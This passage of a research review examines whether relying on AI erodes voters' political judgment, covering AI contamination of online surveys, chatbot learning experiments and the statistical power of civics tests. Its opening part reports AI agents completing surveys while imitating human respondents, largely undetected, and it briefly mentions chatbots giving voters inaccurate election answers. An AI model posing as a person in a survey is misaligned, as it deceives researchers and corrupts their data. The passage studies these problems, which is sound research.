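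In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood showed what AI could do in surveys, not what it is doing. They distinguish people who use AI to help with their answers, AI agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that run their own survey panel accounts without human involvement. They argue that Westwood demonstrated an agent that can complete a survey, but not one that can build up a credible account and take part repeatedly without the panel company noticing. They also object that nobody can independently verify his result because he withheld his code. *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's study, rejected their reply. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, which supplies survey respondents, and another used to advise the company.

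Prolific also funded the main evidence that AI agents are still rare. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the company's detection tool flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16 per cent of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were so poor that the lead researcher thought most came from older, cruder bots. In a trial, the tool had caught all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But 124 surveys are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 2 or 3 per cent, so the study cannot distinguish 1 per cent contamination from none. Westwood pointed to Prolific's financial interest and said outsiders could not check the claims because the company had not shared the tool.

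The evidence so far favours Rothschild and colleagues on how common autonomous agents are, although it comes largely from a company with a stake in the answer and could soon be out of date. But for measuring erosion, the more immediate problem is real people getting help from AI. Researchers can infer little about how often this happens from a low rate of AI agents, particularly on multiple-choice questions, where respondents write no text for a detector to examine.

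Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing detectors easily recognised simple AI use but did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole respondent. Combining several clues from the agents' behaviour improved detection. Telling respondents not to use AI may also work less well than pledges did against search engines. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), such instructions had less effect than other factors, although AI agents that control a web browser often identified themselves and refused to take part.

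Sean Westwood says the technology to verify that a survey participant is a real person already exists (Dartmouth, *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study*, 2026). Verification could keep AI agents out of a survey, but it would not show that the participant had answered without help.

### What supervision costs

The surest way to limit respondents looking up answers is to have an interviewer present. Style and Jerit (2020) report that, in randomised comparisons, people looked up answers more in online surveys than when an interviewer was there.

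| Setting | Control over outside help | Main costs and drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Web survey at home, with a pledge | Weak | Cheap, but relies on honesty |
| Live video call | Moderate | Supervisors' time; some people will refuse to let a stranger watch them |
| Interviewer visits with a tablet | Strong | Travel and repeat visits |
| Test centre | Strong | Rooms, staff and payments to attend; busy people may stay away |
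| School | Strong | Lesson time; leaves out adults |

Face-to-face surveys take many staff. According to YouGov, a researcher running a single comparison in Las Vegas in 2011 brought eight graduate assistants and hired eight professional interviewers, as well as staff to recruit and direct participants. Interviewers for the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills visit people's homes in about 30 countries, so large-scale supervision is possible, but that survey tests literacy, numeracy and problem solving rather than civics.

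A larger unsupervised sample is a poor substitute for supervision. Suppose a web response costs 10 euros and a supervised one costs 150. A budget of 300,000 euros per round then buys either 30,000 web responses, with a minimum detectable change of about 0.02 SD, or 2,000 supervised ones, with a minimum of about 0.09 SD. Suppose also that true unaided skill falls by 0.1 SD, while the share of web respondents who get help rises by 15 percentage points and help raises each of their scores by 1 SD. The web survey would show a precisely estimated but false rise of about 0.05 SD, while the supervised survey would probably detect the fall.

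Researchers could save money by supervising a random part of the sample and using it to estimate how much outside help inflates the web scores. They would have to repeat this in every round, because the amount of help will change. Moving an existing web series entirely to supervised testing would also require running both versions in the same year, as in Annenberg's switch from telephone to web.

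## What do experiments and panels show about AI use and political judgment?

Surveys suggest that about one adult in ten has consulted a chatbot about an election. In short experiments, people who research a political issue with a chatbot learn about as much as people who use a search engine. These experiments measure what people know minutes later, not whether they have lost any skill. Most trials that test people after taking AI help away are in other fields, and several found lower unaided scores.

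### How much do voters delegate?

For *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after the British general election of July 2024. About 41 per cent used chatbots, and 32 per cent of those users, or 13 per cent of eligible voters, had researched current affairs or political issues with one before the election. A separate question about sources of political information gave a lower figure for chatbots, 9 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for television and 29 per cent for internet search.

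In the newest American survey, Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), 8 per cent of 5,273 adults said in October 2026 that they were using chatbots to find out about that year's elections. Most of these users wanted to know where candidates stood or whether something they had heard was accurate. Forty per cent of them, or about 3 per cent of all adults, asked for suggestions on how to vote. The share using chatbots is lower than in the British survey, but the two surveys asked different questions in different countries, so the difference doesn't show a decline.

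Both may undercount people's exposure to AI. Mundo Now's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, that 60 per cent of Americans read the AI summaries in search results. Someone who looks up a candidate may read an AI summary without asking for one.

People can also use a chatbot without delegating their judgment to it. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginia man who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. When he wondered whether to go into his guiding principles, it replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare candidates by criteria he chose. He then set out his political beliefs. He chose the criteria himself and delegated the search for evidence. It is hard to tell, perhaps even for him, whether he also delegated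 the weighing of that evidence.

Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to classify users' messages in 4.30 million conversations from 2023 to 2025. Political content appeared in 3.9 per cent of the conversations, under a definition broad enough to include a complaint to a government agency. Users asked for information, drafts and help with documents far more often than they stated opinions. The conversations came from free public services, a site for comparing models and links that users had chosen to share, so they are not a sample of citizens. A request to summarise a court ruling also does not show whether the user goes on to think about the ruling or simply adopts the summary's conclusion.

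### Learning about an issue with a chatbot

Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, also ran randomised trials. In the main one, 1,147 British adults rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two randomly chosen topics with either a chatbot (584 people) or a search engine (563), and rated the statements again. The researchers used the other two topics for comparison.

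Doing research with chatbots or search led people to believe true statements more and false ones less. The estimated effect was 0.26, and the estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference within 0.05 of zero as negligible. The interval extends beyond that range on both sides, so the trial found no difference but did not establish that the two methods work equally well. Chatbots could still be better than search by up to half the effect of doing research, or worse by up to about a third of it.

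The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports 2,858 participants, of whom 1,711 took part in separate trials comparing different instructions to one model. Telling the model to be persuasive, or to support whatever the user already believed, made no measurable difference to people's beliefs. The institute acknowledges that the sessions were short and covered one country, and suggests tracking long-term effects.

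The comparison with search also depends on how accurate the chatbots are. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI services. In October 2026, 5.1 per cent of the services' answers to voters' questions contained a clear factual error, and 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. Claude and Copilot produced three quarters of the clear errors. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said the testers' automated access may have bypassed some safeguards. The testers replied that they had found comparable results through the ordinary website.

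In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned people in two national American samples to learn about crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT, with Google or with no help. People with ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, and on most measures about as much as people with Google. Those who engaged directly with ChatGPT understood the material better than Google users did.

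How people use a chatbot may matter more than how well it explains. *Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) analyzes 397 conversations that 152 people in the United States and India had with a chatbot about issues such as unemployment and air quality. The chatbot was instructed to guide them through the evidence without giving final answers. Fuller explanations were associated with larger gains in knowledge only through the user's own mental effort, which the researchers inferred from words expressing reasoning or doubt. Longer conversations mainly helped reflective users who already felt able to understand politics. But the researchers didn't assign effort at random, so users who made more effort may simply have been better learners. Everyone used the chatbot, so the study can't compare it with other ways of learning.

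None of these experiments tests whether relying on AI erodes people's skill. Suppose the tram voter asks a chatbot about the loan and learns that interest will add 9 million euros to the cost. A quiz ten minutes later would record a gain in knowledge. To detect a loss of skill, researchers would have to return after she had relied on the chatbot for a year, give her a leaflet about a new swimming pool, and see whether she noticed on her own that it left out the interest.

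### Judging news after the chatbot has gone

Two studies of misinformation come closer to this, because they tested people on news items without help after a chatbot had assisted them.

In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) showed people in the United States, India and Singapore real photographs with false captions. They randomly assigned participants to a fact-checking chatbot, a written explanation, a set of links or no correction. The chatbot led people through checking the picture, the caption and the source, so it could have taught them a reusable method.

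Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group was 0.10 SD better than the control group at telling true from false, or about 0.07 points on the five-point scale. A week later, among the 2,142 people matched across both rounds, the chatbot group had fallen back by 0.10 points relative to the control group, so the two groups were about level again. Jaidka and colleagues see signs that the chatbot caused a real decline, particularly in India and Singapore, but the evidence of any harm is weaker than the evidence that the benefit faded. The combined result could be due to chance (p = 0.09), and the national results varied with how the researchers split the data.

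An earlier experiment involved 894 people in the United States and India. Participants who got political information from a chatbot felt more confident and thought they had learned more than those who read the same content as a list, but they were worse at telling true from false.

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) recruited 105 people for a month-long study. Of these, 67 completed all three sessions and passed the attention checks. In each session they judged news items alone, discussed the same items with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people were using it.

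Over the month, accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell by 15.3 points. That figure reflects tiredness as well as skill, because people had just finished a long series of conversations. Accuracy at the start of each session, a better measure of lasting skill, fell by 6.8 points, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7. The study also had no group that judged news for a month without a chatbot, so boredom could explain some of the decline.

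### Mathematics and medicine

Stronger evidence of lower unaided performance comes from mathematics. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) summarises a randomised trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in which high school students who practised with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version that tutored them step by step reduced the harm but didn't remove it.

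Liu and colleagues ran trials with 1,222 adults. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The AI group solved 57 per cent of them, compared with 74 per cent for the control group, and skipped more problems.

That comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the control group but not those in the AI group who had copied answers. A second trial, with 585 people in the analysis, instead excluded people based on an unaided test at the start. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71 per cent against 77) but remained statistically significant.

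In the second trial, most people in the AI group said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. Both sets of users had similar scores at the start, but they chose how to use the assistant, so a difference in motivation could explain some of the gap.

These trials lasted about 15 minutes, and pay didn't depend on correct answers. Participants may have stopped trying once they could no longer use AI, without losing any ability to work with fractions. If their ability had eroded, they would still do worse after they had rested and had a reason to try.

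*PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a computerised tutoring system over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems that AI could easily solve, and they did worse on later supervised questions. This resembles what the delegation hypothesis predicts, although other changes in schooling after 2022 may have contributed.

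The best-known study of experienced professionals is a 2025 study of endoscopists, doctors who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, their ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6 per cent three months after AI support arrived. Liu and colleagues class this evidence as correlational. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI, so a change in patients or workload could also have lowered detection.

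Applying these results to politics requires several further inferences. A fraction problem has a right answer, but two capable voters can disagree about the tram because they value different things. Endoscopists do the same task many times a week and can lose a routine quickly, whereas most voters study a referendum leaflet once a year at most. Voters may have little routine to lose, or each missed occasion may remove a larger share of their practice. The school students were still learning, so their results are more relevant to teenagers who are developing political judgment than to adults who already have it.

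### Why correlations mislead

Surveys that compare heavy and light users of AI often report worse thinking among the heavy users. One study of 666 people, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found a strong association between heavier AI use and lower critical thinking scores. But participants rated their own critical thinking, so the heavy users may have scored lower because they were more candid or less sure of themselves. *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used short logic tasks instead of self-ratings, but its sample was small because researchers interviewed people one at a time.

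*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) concludes that frequent, unguided use of AI erodes critical thinking when it replaces a person's own reasoning. Because the review set out to collect negative effects, its findings can't show how common harm is.

Even a perfect test would leave the problem of who chooses to use AI. The table shows two imaginary surveys of 1,000 people.

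| | AI has no effect | AI lowers each user's score by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 500 stronger reasoners, scoring 70 without AI use | 20% use AI heavily | 40% use AI heavily |
| 500 weaker reasoners, scoring 50 without AI use | 60% use AI heavily | 10% use AI heavily |
| Average score of heavy users | 55 | 61 |
| Average score of everyone else | 63 | 58 |

In the first survey, heavy users score 8 points lower even though AI has not harmed them, because weaker reasoners rely on it more. In the second, heavy users score 3 points higher even though AI has harmed every user, because stronger reasoners use it more. Either pattern is plausible in politics. People who find a ballot confusing have more reason to ask for help, while people who follow politics closely have more questions to ask.

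Researchers can adjust for characteristics they have measured, such as age. In Pew Research Center's survey, 11 per cent of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4 per cent of older adults, so comparing users with non-users without adjusting for age partly compares younger adults with older ones. Researchers can't adjust in the same way for unmeasured characteristics, such as how much someone enjoys a difficult argument.

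### Interviewing the same people again

A panel study interviews the same people several times, so researchers can compare each person's scores over time. If a voter had a low score of 50 before she used AI and the same score two years later, the low score can't be blamed on AI. Comparing changes in scores instead of the scores themselves removes every difference between people that stays constant, including differences nobody measured.

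Panels don't remove the effects of differences that change over time. Suppose a voter has a baby, starts asking a chatbot about politics because she is short of time, and drops from 60 to 52 on a test of political judgment. The panel data would show her AI use rising as her score fell, although lack of sleep may have caused the drop. Causation can also run the other way, if someone turns to AI because she is finding political arguments harder to follow.

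Frequent interviews help show whether reliance on AI came before or after a decline in political judgment. If reliance in 2027 predicts a decline between 2028 and 2029, while an earlier decline doesn't predict later reliance, it becomes more plausible that reliance erodes judgment. But people get better at a test they have taken before, and those who are struggling may drop out of the panel. Respondents also have to report their AI use accurately, which is difficult when it includes summaries they never asked for.

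### What random assignment identifies

Random assignment deals with these problems by making groups alike on average, but it tests a narrower question than people often suppose. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, point out that researchers can assign someone to talk to a chatbot but can't assign the conversation that follows, because the participant helps create it. In their example, a therapist and an internet troll both talk to a chatbot instructed to be rude. The therapist calms the exchange and the troll escalates it, so two people in the same condition have very different conversations.

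The same would happen in a trial on delegation. Given the same chatbot, one voter might type "Should I vote for the tram?" and accept the reply, while another argues with it for half an hour. Researchers could fairly estimate the effect of being assigned the chatbot by comparing everyone who got it with everyone who didn't. If they instead compared voters who accepted the reply with voters who argued, they would have the same problem as the correlational surveys, because the voters chose how to use it.

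Researchers can better estimate the effect of delegation by randomising how the chatbot behaves. One version could recommend a vote immediately, and another could ask for the user's reasons before giving its own. Individual users would still respond differently, but any systematic difference in later scores between the two groups would come from the chatbot's design.

### The missing study

To test whether delegating to AI erodes political judgment, researchers would have to restrict or encourage AI use among randomly chosen participants for months, then test all participants' unaided judgment on an unfamiliar issue.

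An experiment on loneliness shows that restricting AI use is feasible for at least two weeks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for 14 days and the rest for one day as a control. A browser extension blocked the main services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Eighty per cent of participants completed the final survey of the two-week period, and 81 per cent of those in the 14-day group who completed it had complied fully. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD relative to the control group, but the researchers did not test reasoning.

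Some of their participants asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. In a political trial, a voter without a chatbot might talk more with her neighbours and become better at weighing arguments, or she might follow her brother's advice. Either could change her score, which then wouldn't show what effect practising alone would have had.

Encouragement is gentler. Researchers could give a random half of the participants a free subscription and weekly reminders to ask an AI system about political questions. Many would ignore the reminders, so the effect on those who responded has to be worked out:

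effect on people who changed their behaviour = difference in average scores / difference in the share who delegate

If reminders raise the share of people who delegate by 30 percentage points and the group that receives them scores 0.06 SD lower, the average loss among people who delegate because of the reminders is 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.2 SD.

This calculation assumes that the reminders affect scores only through AI use. An experiment during the 2024 American election campaign shows how this assumption can fail. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) assigned people to follow particular creators and tested their political knowledge midway and at the end. People who received only newsletters also gained knowledge. The newsletters didn't contain the answers, but they probably stimulated interest in current affairs. A trial on delegation should therefore send its control group equally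 frequent messages about the same political issues, without mentioning AI.

A restriction trial needs far fewer people than an encouragement trial. Suppose delegating to AI changes unaided scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and participants' first and last test scores have a correlation of 0.7. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, a restriction trial in which 60 per cent comply for six months needs about 560 people per group at the final test. An encouragement trial that changes the behaviour of 30 per cent needs about 2,200. But paying people 40 dollars a week to give up AI, as Zhao and colleagues did, would cost over 1,000 dollars per person for six months, and those who accept may be the people who depend on AI least.

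The designs also measure different things: encouragement trials show what happens when people start to delegate more, while restriction trials show whether regular users recover a skill when they stop. Finding no recovery would be ambiguous, because the users may never have lost the skill or may need longer to regain it. Zhao and colleagues note that trials of new users will become harder to run as fewer people remain who don't use AI, so an encouragement trial is more urgent.

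Either trial should test participants under supervision before it begins, when it ends and some months later. Each test could use a new leaflet about an invented town and ask people to find what is missing, give reasons on both sides and answer an objection. To keep the tests comparable, researchers should rotate the leaflets between participants so that each appears equally often at every stage. They should again pay for good answers. They should also wait a few days after people's last chatbot session before testing them, to avoid the tiredness that may have affected Rani and colleagues' results.

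If AI use erodes political judgment, the encouraged group would have lower scores that last until the final test, and if people learn from AI, its scores would be higher. Six months may be too short to detect either effect in adults, who could have decades of practice. It would be even less adequate for teenagers, because the harm might be that they never develop the skill, so a trial in schools would have to follow pupils for several years.

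## Could these instruments detect erosion caused by delegation to AI?

Until someone runs a long trial, most evidence about whole populations will come from existing tests and surveys. These could detect a large loss of civic capacity but would probably miss a modest one, and none could show on its own that AI was the cause. Australia has published civics results for pupils tested since chatbots became common, but the American and international results are not out yet.

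### A loss among users shrinks in the average

Suppose 30 per cent of a population regularly lets AI systems form its political judgments, and each of them loses 0.2 SD of unaided skill. A typical user drops from the 50th percentile to the 42nd, but the population average falls by only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 SD, or 6 points on the scale of the international civics test (ICCS) and 2 points on the American one (NAEP).

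Thirty per cent is far above what surveys of adults have found so far. About 3 per cent of American adults asked a chatbot for suggestions on how to vote in 2026. If each of them lost 0.2 SD and no one else's score changed, the average would fall by 0.006 SD, or 0.6 points on a scale like ICCS's. Pupils use AI more, and the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that 46 per cent of those in its member countries use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. Learning from a chatbot is not the same as delegating to it, but if all those pupils lost 0.2 SD, the average would fall by 9 points.

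Gains among some people can also hide losses among others. If 30 per cent of people lose 0.2 SD and another 30 per cent gain as much, the average stays the same and the SD rises only from 100 to about 101.

### What each instrument could detect

If a yearly poll has a margin of error of 3.5 points, the margin on a change between two years is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points. A true change of 5 points would reach significance only about half the time, because random error makes the measured change too small as often as too large. The true change has to be about 7 points for the poll to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

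The table applies the same reasoning to the school tests. The last column assumes the 0.06 SD fall described above.

| Instrument | Standard error of a change | Minimum detectable change | Loss per user needed, if 30% are users | Chance of detecting a 0.06 SD fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICCS, average of 13 countries | 3.0 points | 8.4 points | 0.28 SD | about 50% |
| ICCS, typical single country | 5.2 points | 15 points | 0.5 SD | about 20% |
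| NAEP civics, 2022 to 2026 | 0.85 points | 2.4 points | 0.23 SD | about 67% |
| Yearly poll with a 3.5-point margin | 1.8 points per survey, 2.5 for a change | 7 percentage points | 0.6 SD | about 14% |

The ICCS errors are the ones Schulz and colleagues published for changes between 2016 and 2022. The NAEP figure again assumes equal precision in 2022 and 2026 and includes no linking error. If the link between those two NAEP assessments were as uncertain as the ICCS link, relative to the spread of scores, the minimum detectable change would rise to about 3.5 points. The NAEP link is probably more precise than that because NAEP reuses more of its questions.

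A fall of 0.06 SD would lower the share of adults in the poll who can name all three branches of government from 65 to about 63 per cent, a change few people would notice among the usual yearly swings.

Schulz and colleagues give the average fall in ICCS scores after 2016 as 13 points in their table and 11 in their text. The 13 national changes average 12.7 points, so the table is right, but the two-point difference matters because it is a third of the effect that researchers would be looking for.

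### Why testing more pupils would hardly help

Most of the uncertainty in the ICCS trend comes from the questions used to link the tests. The two averages have standard errors of 1.1 and 0.9 points, which combine to 1.4. The published total is 3.0, so the link must contribute about 2.6.

Testing every eighth-grader in the 13 countries would remove the sampling error but not the linking error, which comes from the shared questions. The minimum detectable change would drop only from 8.4 points to 7.4, which is still more than 6.

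If linking error shrinks with the square root of the number of shared questions, ICCS would need about 150 of them, instead of 55, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 6-point fall. The whole 2022 test had fewer than 150 questions. Linking errors also build up from round to round, so a slow decline over several rounds is harder to measure than its total size suggests. The standard error of the average change from 2009 to 2022 was 4.3 points.

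Larger samples help more in a poll that repeats the same question, because there is no such link to estimate. Detecting a 2-point fall would require roughly 17,000 respondents per round, about ten times as many as in Annenberg's 2025 survey.

Running more survey rounds often improves detection more than spending the same money on larger samples. If political news pushes each year's result up or down by about 2 points, the minimum detectable change with one survey before chatbots and one after is about 10.6 points. Quadrupling both samples reduces it to 8.7. Spending the same money on four yearly surveys before and four after reduces it to 5.3, because the news effects partly cancel out. But nobody can now add surveys from before chatbots, and Annenberg has only one web survey from that period.

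### Which readings come after chatbots?

The civics tests of 2022 came too early for chatbots to explain their falls. The table shows what had been published by October 2026.

| Series | Last reading before wide chatbot use | Published since | Next results | Changes in these years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICCS | 2022 | none | 2028, from 2027 tests | remaining paper countries move to computer |
| NAEP civics | 2022 | none | summer 2027, from 2026 tests | new devices, then a new framework in 2032 |
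| Australian civics test | 2019 | 2024 | no date given here | five-year gap instead of three |
| Annenberg poll | 2022 | 2023 to 2026 | yearly | telephone to web, with a pledge not to look up answers |
| ICILS digital skills | 2023 | none | 2029, from 2028 tests | new AI tasks |
| PISA reading, maths and science | 2022 | 2025 | after 2029 tests | four-year gap instead of three |
| NAEP long-term trend in reading and maths | 2022 (age 9), 2023 (age 13) | 2025 | none planned for 2028 to 2032 | still on paper |

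Australia's result is the closest we have to an early reading. The test took place in May 2024, according to *National Assessment Program Civics and Citizenship 2024*. ACARA (2025), the national curriculum and testing authority, reports that the share of Year 6 pupils reaching the proficient standard fell from 53 per cent in 2019 to 43 per cent in 2024. In Year 10 it fell from 38 to 28 per cent, according to Western Sydney University's *Australian students just recorded the lowest civics scores since testing began*. If scores follow a bell curve, each drop is a little over 0.25 standard deviations.

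AI is unlikely to explain most of the fall. Even if every pupil had delegated heavily and lost 0.2 SD, scores would have fallen less than they did. Year 6 pupils, who are about 12, also lost nearly as much as Year 10 pupils, who had probably used chatbots more. The five years between the tests included the pandemic. The 2019 baseline also has a minor flaw, as ACARA's *NAP sample assessments* reports that the samples fell short in the Northern Territory and, for Year 10, in Tasmania.

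Changes of method will make the coming results harder to interpret, because several countries will move from paper to computers in 2027. According to one account of the same move in 2022, pupils who took ICCS on paper generally did slightly worse, but Storstad, Røe and colleagues (2024), in *ICCS 2022*, say they did slightly better. In Norway they estimate the advantage of paper at about 6 points, as large as the AI effect imagined here. That is a small part of Norway's 35-point fall since 2016, but they consider a change of mode to be, in many ways, a break in the series.

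### Falling reading scores

Weaker reading can lower civics scores, and reading scores have fallen widely. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that average reading scores fell by 14 points between 2022 and 2025 in 35 member countries, and maths scores by 9. Science scores did not change significantly. If weaker reading lowered civics scores by half as much as reading scores fell, civics scores would drop by 7 points without any specific loss of civic skill.

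OECD (2026) reports that average reading scores fell 28 points over ten years. Half of that fall came in the last three years, which offers some support for blaming AI, but the average had been declining since about 2012. The OECD discusses attention, classroom disruption, reading habits, digital devices and the pandemic as likely causes, but does not single out chatbots.

American results are mixed. According to NCES's *Reading and Mathematics Scores Improve for 9-Year-Old Students* (2026), 9-year-olds improved in both subjects between 2022 and 2025, while 13-year-olds' scores did not change between 2023 and 2025. But American 15-year-olds' PISA reading scores fell by 14 points between 2022 and 2025. Besides the difference in age, the NCES test uses short texts on paper, whereas PISA success rates have fallen fastest on tasks with long texts. A referendum leaflet might resemble either the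 short texts or the long ones.

Researchers could adjust civics scores for reading ability. But if chatbots have made pupils worse readers, and worse readers do worse in civics, the adjustment would hide part of the harm the researchers are trying to measure.

### Effort, the pandemic and changing classrooms

Pupils in most countries reported making less effort on PISA in 2025 than in 2022 or 2018. The OECD also found that the share of "hasty readers", who gave fast and wrong answers to simple statements, rose from almost 7 per cent in 2018 to 11 per cent in 2025. If 4 per cent of pupils began rushing through a civics test and scored 100 points below their ability, the average would fall by 4 points without any loss of skill. That fall would be two thirds of the imagined AI effect.

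Longer school closures were not consistently followed by larger drops in scores. Colombia and Costa Rica both closed schools for around 20 weeks in early 2020, but reading scores between 2022 and 2025 fell by 9 points in Colombia and did not change significantly in Costa Rica. Sweden, which had no closures in early 2020, lost 21 points. In civics, Sweden lost 15 points between 2016 and 2022, while Colombia lost 30. Closures may have made the decline worse, but they cannot fully explain it. The pandemic may also have had slower effects, for example by making it more normal to miss school. Among fourth-graders in OECD countries, the share absent at least once every other week rose from 10.7 per cent in 2019 to 14.8 per cent in 2023.

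Migration changes the mix of pupils. If the share of recent arrivals rises by 4 percentage points and they score 50 points lower than others, the average falls by 2 points. The OECD found that changes in the student population do not explain the overall decline in PISA, though they could matter in a particular country.

Lower secondary teachers also spent more of their class time keeping order in 2024 (16 per cent) than in 2018 (13 per cent). A country's ICCS score could fall just because it moved civics lessons from the eighth year to the ninth, after pupils have taken the test.

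### Comparing groups that use AI more and less

Comparing score changes between a group with high AI adoption and one with low adoption would remove influences that affect both equally. It would also remove most of the linking error, because both groups answer the same questions. Researchers could then estimate the loss per user as in an encouragement trial, by dividing the extra fall in the high-adoption group's scores by the difference between the two groups' shares of AI users.

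Countries are poor groups to compare. Between 2016 and 2022, changes in national average ICCS scores ranged from a rise of 2 points to a fall of 35, with an SD of 13.5. If changes vary as much between 2022 and 2027, a comparison of high and low AI adopters among the 19 returning countries could detect only differences of about 17 points or more. If the share of students using AI differed by 30 percentage points between the two groups, users would have to lose an average of nearly 0.6 SD in student scores to produce a difference that large.

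Groups within countries are larger and more alike, but researchers have to define them by a characteristic they recorded before chatbots, such as family background. Each round tests different pupils, so researchers cannot look up the 2022 scores of people who later became heavy users. Between 2022 and 2025, PISA reading scores fell by 20 points among advantaged pupils and by 4 among disadvantaged ones. Suppose surveys showed that 60 per cent of advantaged pupils and 40 per cent of disadvantaged ones used AI regularly. Dividing the 16-point difference in decline by the 0.2 difference in the share of users would give a loss of 80 points per user. An effect that large is hard to believe, so something else would probably have affected the two groups differently.

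Checking whether the groups followed similar trends before 2022 would expose some of these problems, but not spillovers. A teacher who stops setting essays because some pupils use chatbots takes practice away from the whole class, so the comparison would understate the harm. The method will also weaken as the remaining groups adopt AI.

PISA's comparison of AI users and non-users has the same selection problem as other surveys. The OECD reports that pupils who did not use AI to draft written assignments outscored those who did. Among frequent users, those who used it to learn and had been taught to judge its output did better than those without such guidance. A stronger design would assign AI access by lottery, for example if a school system had enough licences for only half of its schools and chose them at random.

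### Most voters never take these tests

The best civics tests sample pupils aged about 14, who will make up only a small part of the electorate for many years. In a country with equal numbers of voters at every age from 18 to 80, people who turned 14 in 2023 or later will be about 14 per cent of the electorate in 2035. If all of them had lost 0.2 SD, the average for the whole electorate would fall by only 0.03 SD.

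Scores at 14 or 15 are also an unreliable guide to later skill. The OECD compared pupils who took PISA in 2009 with people born in about the same years who later took its Survey of Adult Skills. In England, Norway, Hungary, South Korea and Lithuania, literacy was higher in early adulthood than at 15. By about 30, it was higher still in England and Norway but back near the level at 15 in the other three countries. The surveys differ in design, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that adults in some countries were already losing earlier gains by 2023, when few could have relied on chatbots for long. Researchers would therefore need to compare any later decline among adults with the usual pattern for their age.

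A supervised civics test of adults would fill the gap. With a simple random sample and identical questions in each round, it would need about 4,400 people per round to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of 0.06 standard deviations. At 150 euros per person, each round would cost roughly 650,000 euros. Even if the first round took place in 2027, the adults tested would already have had access to chatbots for more than four years.
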